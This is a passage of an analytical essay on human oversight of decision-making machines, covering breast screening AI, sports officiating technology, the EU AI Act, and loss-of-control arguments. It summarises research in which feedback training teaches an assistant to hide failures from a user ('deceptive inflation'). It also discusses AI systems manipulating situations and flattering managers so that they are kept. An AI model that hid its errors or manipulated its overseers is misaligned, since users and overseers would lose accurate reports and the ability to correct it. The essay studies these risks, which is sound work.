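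A trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, tested the next arrangement, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Examinations that the program scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the program's help. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that 19,917 examinations fell into the unread group and that the number of readings dropped from 62,602, or two per woman, to 22,768. Every examination also had the standard double reading for comparison, so no woman in the trial depended on the program alone.

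In September 2026 Vara received the first European authorisation for a program to clear mammograms by itself, MedTech Dive reports. If the program rates an examination as clearly normal, a screening service may send out a normal result that no radiologist has checked. At least one radiologist must read every other examination. A year earlier, according to RT Medical, Vara had won approval for its program to replace one of the two readers. The new approval doesn't require anyone to use the program this way, and each country's screening service will follow its own guidelines. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the largest published evidence tested a different use of the program. In the German study, radiologists read every scan, and the result for unread scans was only a calculation.

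The European Union's AI Act requires continuous human oversight of high-risk systems. Vara met this requirement partly by using software to monitor its breast screening AI. The software sets the AI's cut-off at each site and tracks changes in equipment and daily performance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. People therefore oversee the AI's statistics but not its individual decisions about women with clearly normal results.

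Other health services have not gone as far. An Italian guideline described in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) suggests using AI to decide whether a scan needs one reader or two. In November 2026 England's health service began inviting women to a trial that will include nearly 700,000 of them. NHS England promises in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that a specialist will still see every scan.

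In 2018 the American regulator authorised a program called IDx-DR to check photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a clinician interpreting the result. In a trial of 900 people, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. Mammography programs that performed about as well as radiologists did not get similar independence until eight years later. IDx-DR is used in ordinary doctors' offices, where there is usually no eye specialist to replace and the retina might otherwise go unexamined.

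### Tennis, with and without line judges

Until 2006, officials in professional tennis decided whether a ball was in or out. Players then gained the right to appeal to Hawk-Eye, which uses several cameras to reconstruct the ball's path with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. More recently, many tournaments have let machines make every line call.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied the move from the first arrangement to the second. Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could appeal to it, so the researchers could check officials' calls under both systems. They compared 109 matches without appeals and 589 with them. For every 100 balls that landed within 10 centimetres of a line, the errors were:

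| | Without appeals | With appeals, officials' first call | With appeals, final call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Wrongly called out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

Final decisions in tennis improved by about a third with Hawk-Eye. Although Hawk-Eye recorded where every ball landed, 72% of the officials' mistakes still stood. It decided a call only when a player challenged it, and players were allowed two or three unsuccessful challenges per set.

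The prospect of an appeal also made officials more likely to call close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 2 centimetres outside the line, wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from a base of about 25%. Among balls that landed equally close on the inside, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Almog and colleagues suggest that officials were avoiding wrong "out" calls because those are more awkward to reverse. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, the challenger usually wins the point. An "out" call has already stopped the rally, so if it is overturned, the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, in front of a crowd that has just watched the mistake on a large screen. After a public reversal, officials tended to avoid the same mistake for the rest of the match.

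Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) covered an earlier version of the study, which found that officials made 8% fewer mistakes once a machine could overrule them. The November 2026 revision still estimates a fall of about that size, but the fall is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for differences between matches. On serves that landed within 2 centimetres of a line, mistakes rose by 7.3 percentage points. There is much stronger evidence that officials changed the kind of mistakes they made than that they became more accurate.

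Wimbledon moved to the third arrangement in 2025, when an automated system replaced its line judges. During a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, an operator mistakenly switched the system off for part of the court, and it missed three balls in one game. Nobody had told the chair umpire it was off, but he called two of the balls out himself. Kartal hit the third out when Pavlyuchenkova needed one point to win the game. The umpire heard no call, so he stopped play, found that the system hadn't tracked the ball, and ordered the players to repeat the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost the game but won the match.

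An automated line-calling system is silent both when a ball is in and when the system is off. The umpire had the formal authority to call the third ball out, as he had the other two, but the tournament no longer had a line judge watching that line. The club apologised and removed the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking by hand. That prevents the same accident, but it also takes away one way for a person to stop the machine.

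### Baseball and the strike zone

In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing, the umpire traditionally judges whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible area above home plate. South Korea's league gave all these calls to a machine in 2024. In Major League Baseball, the top North American league, umpires still make each call, but since the start of the 2026 season the batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to challenge it immediately and have a machine decide. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the machine upholds the umpire's call.

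Players made 10,557 challenges during the regular season and won 5,686, or 54%, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. The rate had hardly changed since mid-June, when Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* listed 4,452 challenges, with 53% of the calls overturned. Players challenge only calls that look doubtful, so these rates are much higher than umpires' overall error rate. Umpires make about 150 ball-strike calls in a game, and in 2025 individual umpires got between 91% and 96% of them right. At that rate, a game would contain between 6 and 14 mistakes, of which challenges corrected about 2.3.

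People still decide when to appeal to the machine, which is a skill of its own, and they often do it badly. Catchers, who crouch directly behind the plate, won 59% of their challenges, while batters won 49%. One batter, Yandy Díaz, came to the plate 686 times without challenging a call. *Challenge or Pass?* describes a batter who accepted a wrongly called third strike with two teammates on base, which ended the inning. The Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026) reports that the Dodgers' manager barred one player from challenging because he was so bad at it.

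Umpires changed their calls too. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than four million pitches from 2015 to 2026. Umpires wrongly called strikes on 41.9% of ordinary fastballs just outside the zone in earlier seasons, and on 25.0% in 2026. They still wrongly called balls on about 15% of those just inside. In effect, umpires had moved the edge of their zone closer to the machine's, but their ability to tell which side of an edge a ball had passed improved no faster than in previous years. The league had also changed its official measurements for the machine, so appeals may not be the only cause. But the machine probably influenced calls on many pitches that nobody challenged.

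The strike zone the machine uses is a compromise. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, trace seven years of trials in which the league tried to automate a rule that its rulebook already seemed to define exactly. The rulebook describes a three-dimensional box whose height depends on how the batter stands. When the machine enforced a box, players complained that it called strikes on steep curveballs that clipped a corner, which umpires had always called balls. Cameras also had trouble measuring a batter's stance reliably. The league tried several heights for the zone, partly to see which would produce more action for spectators. It settled on a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height.

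An umpire who follows the rulebook can therefore be wrong by the machine's definition. The machine measures the ball's position better than any umpire could, but its measurements couldn't determine where the strike zone should be. Officials, players and umpires had to agree on that before the machine could overrule anyone.

### Why authority moved further in some places

Better perception made machines worth considering, but other factors determined how much authority they received. Hawk-Eye could locate a tennis ball to within a few millimetres in 2006, but Wimbledon kept its line judges for another nineteen years. The top American and Korean baseball leagues could both automate every ball-strike call, but only the Korean league did.

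Authority moved to machines most easily where people agreed on what counts as a right answer. Tennis lines are painted on the court, so once people trusted the cameras, they had little left to argue about. Baseball had to create an agreed answer for the strike zone. It is still working on one for the checked swing, in which a batter starts to swing and stops, because the rulebook doesn't say how far the bat can go. Worbowski's *90 Percent Fewer Ejections* cites league figures showing that umpires ejected 90% fewer people for disputes over balls and strikes in 2026 but 65% more for disputes over checked swings. The league is now considering appeals for checked swings too, under a rule tried in the minor leagues that counts a swing if the bat turns more than 45 degrees. In breast screening, everyone agrees on what cancer is, but it may take years to learn whether a cleared scan was read correctly.

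Cost had more influence on which decisions moved to machines first. In 2007, Hawk-Eye cost $40,000 to $50,000 per court for a week. At 25 matches with 25 close calls each, the higher price works out to $80 per close call, which is expensive for an appeal system but less so if the machine also replaces up to nine line judges. Screening services are short of radiologists, who spend most of their reading time on women who don't have cancer. For that reason, software is first being allowed to decide normal results on its own. These decisions are also among the hardest to check, because mistakes take so long to appear.

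Speed affects whether an appeal can repair a mistake. In baseball, the pitch is over when the umpire calls it, so changing a ball to a strike takes little more than the ten seconds of animation on the stadium screen. In tennis, a wrong "out" call stops a rally that nobody can resume. A machine can prevent that only by making the first call, so tennis has a reason to automate fully that baseball mostly lacks. Mammograms can wait for a second reader, so time pressure is no reason to remove people from the decision.

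Liability matters much more to doctors than to umpires. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. If the program is right more often than the doctor, following it may be legally safer even when the doctor has doubts. The body that handles negligence claims against England's health service has reportedly received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. When no radiologist reads a scan, somebody else has to accept responsibility for mistakes. The Córdoba researchers named legal and ethical questions among the obstacles to using their method, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

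Baseball chose a challenge system largely because people preferred it. In the league's 2024 survey, reported by Wang and colleagues, 54% of players and coaches wanted challenges, 38% wanted umpires alone and 8% wanted the machine to make every call. Among fans, 23% wanted full automation. Many people in baseball value the catcher's skill at receiving a pitch so that it looks like a strike, which works only if a human is making the call. Challenges leave more mistakes uncorrected than full automation would, which is reasonable for a game, but patients would have less reason to accept a radiologist's mistakes.

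Public trust in the machine doesn't depend only on how well it performs. When Wang and colleagues interviewed fans, the league had published no official accuracy figures for its system, but one fan put its accuracy at 99%, citing the animation. The animation shows the ball's reconstructed path, and it looks just as precise when the reconstruction is wrong.

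## Oversight by people who perceive less than the machine

Hospitals and sports leagues that let machines decide usually keep someone to catch the machine's mistakes. According to the second half of step 5, this can't restore human control, because people can't correct mistakes they can't see. Whether that is right depends on how the overseer checks a decision, and making it again is only one way to check.

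### Checking a better predictor

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including laws and guidelines, from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen require officials to keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Most of the policies rely on a person to catch the algorithm's errors case by case. But agencies adopt these algorithms because they predict better than the staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions, a task Green thinks is harder than making them.

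Suppose an algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer in 95% of cases and a caseworker in 80%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 23% of cases, and the algorithm will be right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. Accuracy falls to 80% if the caseworker overrules the algorithm every time they disagree, and stays at 95% if she never does. Unless one kind of error does far more harm than the other, she helps only if she can pick out the 4 in every 23 disagreements where she is right.

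British and European guidance makes her position harder by warning that if staff agree with an algorithm too often, the decision may count as solely automated. So to count as an overseer, she has to overrule the algorithm regularly, even if most of her corrections make things worse. Judges in several American jurisdictions regularly overrule algorithms, often to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Green cites evidence that this has raised detention rates and that judges are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

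Some evidence is more encouraging. Child protection staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's errors, perhaps because they knew things about a case that the score left out. Most of the rules Green surveyed don't address whether an overseer has such knowledge.

### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act has a detailed rule of this kind. Its current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. It lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

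| Duty | Can an overseer do it without seeing the machine's error? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance | Partly. She can learn its error rates, but not spot the error in front of her |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Yes, but this doesn't show which output to doubt |
| Interpret the output correctly | Partly. She can learn what a score of 8 means, but not whether this patient deserves an 8 |
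| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Yes, but she wouldn't know when |
| Stop the system | Yes, with the same difficulty |

The last two duties give the overseer formal authority, and the others are supposed to tell her when to use it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, arguing that an effective overseer needs the power to change the result, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. A manufacturer can supply the power by fitting a stop button. Knowledge is much harder to supply, and Sterz and colleagues point out that the law doesn't mention understanding the system's input. There is also no clear test of success. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that defining when oversight is truly effective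 "remains a challenge".

For systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The rule is sensible for faces because people can compare two photographs themselves, but Green reports that police in London judged a system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Under the Act, governments that consider the rule disproportionate can exempt the police and border control from it.

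None of these duties applies yet. Lawmakers postponed them in 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The first group includes systems used in recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and the second includes medical devices, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the Act only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards. A diagnostic program that goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore avoid these duties for years.

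### When nobody can follow the computation

One way to check an answer is to retrace how somebody reached it, but epistemic opacity rules this out. Humphreys, whom Ratti quotes, calls a process essentially opaque to a person at a given time if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all the elements that matter to the result. A doctor who hasn't read the manual faces only ordinary opacity, which training can remove. Essential opacity comes from the limits of human minds, so more effort won't remove it, though a new method of analysis might.

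Ratti gives an example from psychiatry. Specialists who help build a program that reads brain scans may choose what it measures, such as the thickness of the cortex, and can then discuss whether a result makes sense. A neural network that builds its own measurements may rely on something psychiatry has no name for.

Developers often respond by adding an explanation, such as a map of the parts of a scan that most influenced the answer. But most of these explanations are approximations that a second program calculates afterwards. Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. In experiments that Green reviews, explanations didn't help people use predictions better, and sometimes led them to trust wrong predictions more. People may also trust explanations that have no basis in how the algorithm works.

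### Rewarding what looks good

Opacity hides existing errors, and training can create new ones where people can't look. Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two pieces of a model's work and training moves the model towards the kind of work they choose. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when those people see only part of what the model did.

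In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that an attempt succeeds 40% of the time. A success is worth +5 to the user. A failure is worth −5, or −6 if the assistant hides the error, because the fault is then harder to find. Doing nothing is worth 0. The user sees only the log. When it is blank, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so she values a blank log at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

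| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | 0 | −1.2 |
| Tries, and shows any error | −1 | −1 |
| Tries, and hides any error | −1.6 | +1.28 |

The user ranks the three in exactly the reverse of their true order, so training on her choices would produce the worst one. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A model can also accept a worse result just to make a good impression, for example by filling its log with detail that reassures the user but wastes her time. They call this overjustification. They proved that if training on such feedback doesn't produce the truly best behaviour, the result must include at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes that feedback is unlimited and that the same events always look the same to the user.

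The user misjudges the assistant because she doesn't know that a blank log always means a failure once the assistant has learned to hide every failure. If she knew, she would see how bad the hiding is. Developers can sometimes correct for her mistake if they know what she can't see and what she assumes about it. In other cases, her feedback fits several different sets of wishes, and more feedback won't show which set is hers.

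Training on human feedback removes the errors that raters notice and can reward the ones they miss, so an overseer with the same blind spots will think the system is better than it is.

Later experiments suggest that simple help for the overseer doesn't solve the problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people to judge answers to difficult questions after talking to a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both possible answers beforehand helped people when the model was wrong, but didn't help overall. In a second study, people checked the model's answers by searching online and became more confident in those answers, even wrong ones.

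In an earlier experiment, people working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people had probably answered the questions they already knew and followed the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so its benefit shrinks as models improve.

### Losing the skill to check

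Overseers may also get worse at doing the task themselves. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a program. It included only the 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the program arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

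Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, but the study had no comparison group. The patients may have differed between the two periods, for example if doctors chose to use the program on the more suspicious cases. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last.

Even if the fall is real, it wouldn't make the program bad for patients. In two randomised trials, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If the gain with AI is 9 points and the loss without it is 6, patients as a group would be worse off only if doctors worked without the program more than 60% of the time. This figure is rough because the studies took place in different hospitals.

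The loss matters more for oversight, because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided is presumably also less likely to notice one that the program has missed. Doctors who train with the program may never learn to find adenomas unaided, but the Polish study can't show this because it followed experienced doctors.

### Scoring the machine afterwards

Green's claim that checking is harder than predicting holds when the only way to check an answer is to work it out again, but often there are other ways. If a machine's output is that 8,051 isn't prime, you could spend several minutes looking for factors to confirm it, but if the output also includes the factors, 83 and 97, you only need to multiply them.

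An overseer who perceives less than a machine can still check its predictions if the outcomes later become known. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then compared its warnings with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that the staff couldn't measure these error rates because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. The researchers needed only records and a definition of sepsis to do so, not the ability to predict sepsis better than the program.

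Judging a machine by its track record takes many cases, and sometimes years. Suppose a program that clears mammograms gets worse, and the cancers it misses rise from 1.6 to 2 per 1,000 women. Among 10,000 women, it would miss 20 cancers instead of 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 100,000 women, it would miss 200 instead of 160, which is probably too large a difference to be chance.

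The overseer also has to score the machine on the right outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose work Sánchez also reviews, audited an algorithm that selected American patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Its predictions were accurate, but hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm treated the Black patients as healthier. Scoring its cost predictions more carefully would not have revealed this fault. In a simulation, predicting illness instead of cost raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

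### Comparing instruments

If nobody ever learns the right answers, an overseer can still compare machines with one another. Say three programs answer the same yes-or-no questions, and program i is right with probability pᵢ, whatever the true answer. If their errors are independent, programs i and j agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ), which rearranges to 2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

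Three pairs give three equations, and if every program does better than guessing, the solution for the first is

2p₁ − 1 = √[(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)].

Suppose an overseer can't answer any of the questions herself but sees that programs 1 and 2 agree on 86% of cases, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%. If p₁ is the share of cases program 1 gets right, then 2p₁ − 1 = √(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = 0.9, so she can calculate that program 1 is right 95% of the time. The same method gives 90% for program 2 and 80% for program 3.

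Estimating accuracy from agreement rates assumes that the programs make their mistakes independently. Two programs trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, in which case they will agree more often and both look more accurate than they are. No one can detect this from the three agreement rates alone. Programs trained on feedback from the same people could share the blind spots that Lang and colleagues describe. Comparing instruments that work in different ways is safer. A tissue sample, for example, is a good test of a flag from REDMOD because it doesn't depend on the texture of the image.

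### Seventeen million lines

A machine can also supply a result in a form that is easy to check. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

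The proof was 17 million lines long. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take more than 23 years of full-time work. But it was written in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a computer can check each step without mathematical insight. The final checking program is small enough for experts to examine, and others can write their own versions and compare the results. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after several independent checks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own computer checks, which confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November. A person could read the shorter version in about five weeks at the same pace.

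People still had to check that the final statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer can confirm only that the steps lead to that statement. If somebody had defined the function in the hypothesis incorrectly, the computer would have certified a proof about a different function. The statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof, so experts can read them.

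The 17-million-line proof is opaque by Humphreys's definition, since nobody can know all its steps. Mathematicians nevertheless have better grounds for accepting it than for accepting many shorter proofs that a few referees have read. They don't need to trust Claude, because a proof with a gap fails the check no matter who wrote it or why, whereas a fluent argument may persuade a reader despite a hidden gap. The check doesn't provide understanding, so a mathematician can be certain that the hypothesis is true without knowing why.

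### Which decisions allow such checks

People can oversee a machine by checking proofs of its answers when they can state exactly what counts as a right answer and have everything they need to judge it. A school timetable meets both conditions, since anyone can confirm that no teacher has two classes at once without knowing how the machine produced it. A claim that a patient has no cancer does not, because it depends on the state of her body, which logic alone cannot establish.

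Weaker kinds of help are possible. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped doctors find cancers and adenomas because inspecting a marked spot takes little effort, whereas checking a complete diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. This would explain why GPT-4 helped the physicians who consulted it so little, though nobody has tested the idea directly. Sterz and colleagues describe another method, in which a machine gives a set of possible answers that has, say, a 95% probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks this has made the joint decisions more accurate. But the 95% is an average over cases like those used to set up the system, so it may not hold when new cases differ from those.

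The methods apply very unevenly to the decisions discussed so far:

| Decision | Scoring outcomes later | Comparing instruments | Easily checked result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a mathematical proof | Not needed | Yes, with another checking program | Yes |
| Testing a patient after a flagged scan | Yes, often within weeks | Yes, with a tissue sample | Only if the machine marks something visible |
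| Clearing a mammogram | After up to three years, over many thousands of women | Partly, with a different program or a radiologist | No |
| Choosing surgery or monitoring | Only for the treatment given | Partly, with a randomised trial | No |
| Choosing who gets the last operating slot | Only once people agree on what counts as right | No | Only whether the machine followed the agreed rule |

Decisions are easiest to oversee when they are frequent, show results quickly and leave time to repair mistakes. Scoring helps little with a one-time, irreversible decision, because the score arrives too late to use. Step 5 is therefore too sweeping as a claim about all oversight, but it is much more plausible for decisions that are rare, slow to show results or hard to undo.

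### Do scientists keep control?

Ratti thinks Humphreys exaggerates how far machine learning pushes scientists out of their own work. Ratti adapts an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons and says that scientists control a tool to the extent that two conditions hold. *Tracking* means that the tool works according to the standards of their field, and that they can determine whether it does. *Tracing* means that somebody can explain, in the field's terms, how the tool produced its result. A standard laboratory method for copying DNA meets both conditions because biologists can compare each step with accepted benchmarks and explain how the steps led to the outcome.

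Neural networks often do badly on both conditions, but Ratti argues that this matters only for some purposes. Biologists who want to explain how a cancer develops need to know which parts of a model correspond to which genes and processes, and they can't find this out with large models. If they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the model's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements, so tracking is still possible. Ratti adds that people make many of the choices that shape a model, including what data it learns from and whether false alarms or misses count for more.

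The tumour example is convincing, but tracking is then another way of comparing instruments, and it fails where no second instrument exists. The point about human choices is weaker, because choosing how to build a system gives people influence over it but doesn't tell them when it is wrong. The researchers who trained the pneumonia network chose its data and its task, and it still learned to rely on which hospital an X-ray came from.

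Ratti accepts that control is only partial and that the tools also influence the scientists. Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted to explain how diseases work. Models that classify well but explain badly encourage them to do more classifying and to judge their work by how well it predicts. The tools have therefore affected which questions scientists pursue, even though no machine has overruled anyone and every result may pass its checks.

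### From the overseer to the institution

Green would move the main check on an algorithm from the person at the screen to the decision to adopt it. An agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task. If it wanted staff to oversee the algorithm, it would need experimental evidence that they can, preferably from tests first with ordinary people and then with the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need similar approval from the city council to use surveillance technology.

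A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows why the level of oversight matters. Police arrested a Black man because a face recognition system had falsely matched him. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation, though the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers saw only one match, while the department could have known the error rate and decided whether to use the system at all. Green argues that rules requiring human oversight let leaders take credit for an algorithm's successes and blame their staff for its failures.

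This is a better answer to step 5 than asking overseers to be more alert, because it depends on facts people can learn without perceiving as well as the machine. A city council can understand an error rate of 96% even though it can't tell whether a face match is right. Hospitals that had followed Green's procedure would have wanted independent evidence on the sepsis program before they bought it. Green would let an algorithm decide mostly by itself where the task needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, since too much human involvement could make the results worse. Those decisions would then pass to machines, as in step 4, but people would still control which machines decide what.

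The proposal has drawbacks. It leaves decisions with people by default until the evidence is available, which harms anyone the algorithm would have served better. Where results take years, the vendor may replace the product before the evidence is available. Distribution shift can also make an approval out of date, as the London mammography sites showed, so Green asks agencies to keep monitoring after adoption. A council may see as little of the whole situation as the user with the blank log if its report comes from the department that wants the system and the figures come from the vendor. Independent testers would help if somebody pays them and gives them access.

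An institution's control also depends on being able to withdraw its approval. A hospital can stop using a colonoscopy program, but that option is less useful if its doctors no longer find adenomas well without it. Sánchez proposes testing doctors regularly without AI and recording how often they disagree with it, though nobody has yet shown that such measures make patients safer. A hospital could also switch the program off for a random tenth of its procedures. That would keep the doctors in practice and show how much the program helps, but if the trials are a guide, in roughly one in ten of those patients doctors would miss adenomas that they would have found with the program on.

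## From single decisions to control over society's direction

Each handover described so far concerns one kind of decision in one place. A screening service can let a program clear mammograms, and a tennis tournament can do without line judges, while people go on governing the country. According to step 5, people no longer control the outcome once most decisions have passed to machines. That is true only if something connects the separate handovers.

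### The argument from inferiority

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, has five premises:

- **A.** AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions.
- **B.** Most decisions will therefore probably go to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
- **C.** AI systems will often be able to take further decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they can manipulate situations.
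- **D.** If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
- **E.** A future that people don't control will be bad by human values.

Premises A and B roughly match steps 1 to 4, but they don't depend on perception. A machine could be superior because it thinks better, costs less or works faster. A program that reads scans no better than a radiologist might still replace the radiologist because it is cheaper.

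Premise C has no counterpart in the five steps. Experiments in which AI out-argued champion debaters give it some support, since a persuasive machine can influence decisions that formally belong to someone else. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted by AI Impacts, compares humanity to an eight-year-old with no adult allies who inherits a trillion-dollar company. He has to hire someone to run it, and dishonest applicants can interview as well as honest ones. Hiring is the only decision he makes himself, and it may give the company away.

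Whether premise D is true depends on how one counts decisions. On a half-hour drive, a driver makes hundreds of small choices about steering and braking and one about where to go. A car that takes over all the small ones makes more than 99% of the decisions, but the passenger still chooses the destination. A government that handed over only the decision to launch its nuclear missiles would keep almost all of its decisions but lose perhaps the most important one. The share of decisions that machines make is therefore a poor measure of control. It matters more whether people can still change the results they care about.

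### Why better software hasn't disempowered its owners

A main counterargument from AI Impacts is that people don't generally lose power by owning software that far outperforms them, even if it makes many decisions while carrying out their wishes. A bank's fraud filter blocks thousands of card payments a day, faster than any clerk could review them. The bank's managers don't lose power because they chose the filter's purpose, see the resulting losses and complaints, and can replace it.

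This is good evidence about fraud filters, but AI may differ from them in important ways. One is that it can do a wider range of tasks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that calculators took over arithmetic but left people to work out when to use it, whereas AI can increasingly do both. When earlier machines took over a task, people could move to the harder work around it, including supervising the machines, but they can't do that if AI is better at the harder work too.

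Unlike a fraud filter, an AI model that managers ask to compare suppliers, summarise complaints and draft the budget can also influence whether the bank keeps it. It can do this without planning to. If its developers trained it on human approval, it may have learned to write reports that managers like.

The most important difference between AI and earlier tools such as spreadsheets may be that AI could replace people whose cooperation the powerful have always needed. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but writes here for himself, makes this argument in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026). Rulers have depended on soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. A state with autonomous weapons, an automated bureaucracy and tax revenue from data centres would depend on them much less. In Ball's scenario the machines might still obey somebody,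 so most people could lose control to other people rather than to the machines.

### How one handover leads to another

Competition can turn separate choices to delegate decisions to AI into a general shift. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people with AI help. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a strong reason to let the AI systems run it without them.

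The shift can happen even if some owners refuse to let machines decide. Suppose two groups of companies start out the same size. One group lets machines decide and grows 10% a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows 5%. The companies run by people make up 28% of the total after 20 years and 9% after 50, even though they have kept growing and their managers have not changed course.

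The example assumes that keeping people involved worsens performance. Where a person still notices things that the machine misses, competition favours the company that keeps the person. Governments can also remove the competitive disadvantage of keeping people by binding every company to the same rule. No large airline can save money by flying with one pilot while regulators require two. Where no such rule exists, caution puts a company at a greater disadvantage. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it had paused training of its strongest models that September to work on safety, and that the pause had a "real competitive cost". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

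Dependence makes a handover harder to reverse. Suppose a hospital starts using a program instead of radiologists to read one kind of scan. In the first year, switching back would cost $1 million, because the radiologists still work there. Ten years later, the hospital would have the same formal right to switch back, but it would have to recruit and train a new department for $20 million. If the program then developed a fault that would cause $5 million worth of harm, the hospital would lose less by keeping the program, whereas in the first year it would have switched back.

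Dependence can begin before the machine arrives. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. Training a radiologist takes more than ten years, so if students avoid the field now because of such a forecast, hospitals may need the machine later even if the forecast was too optimistic.

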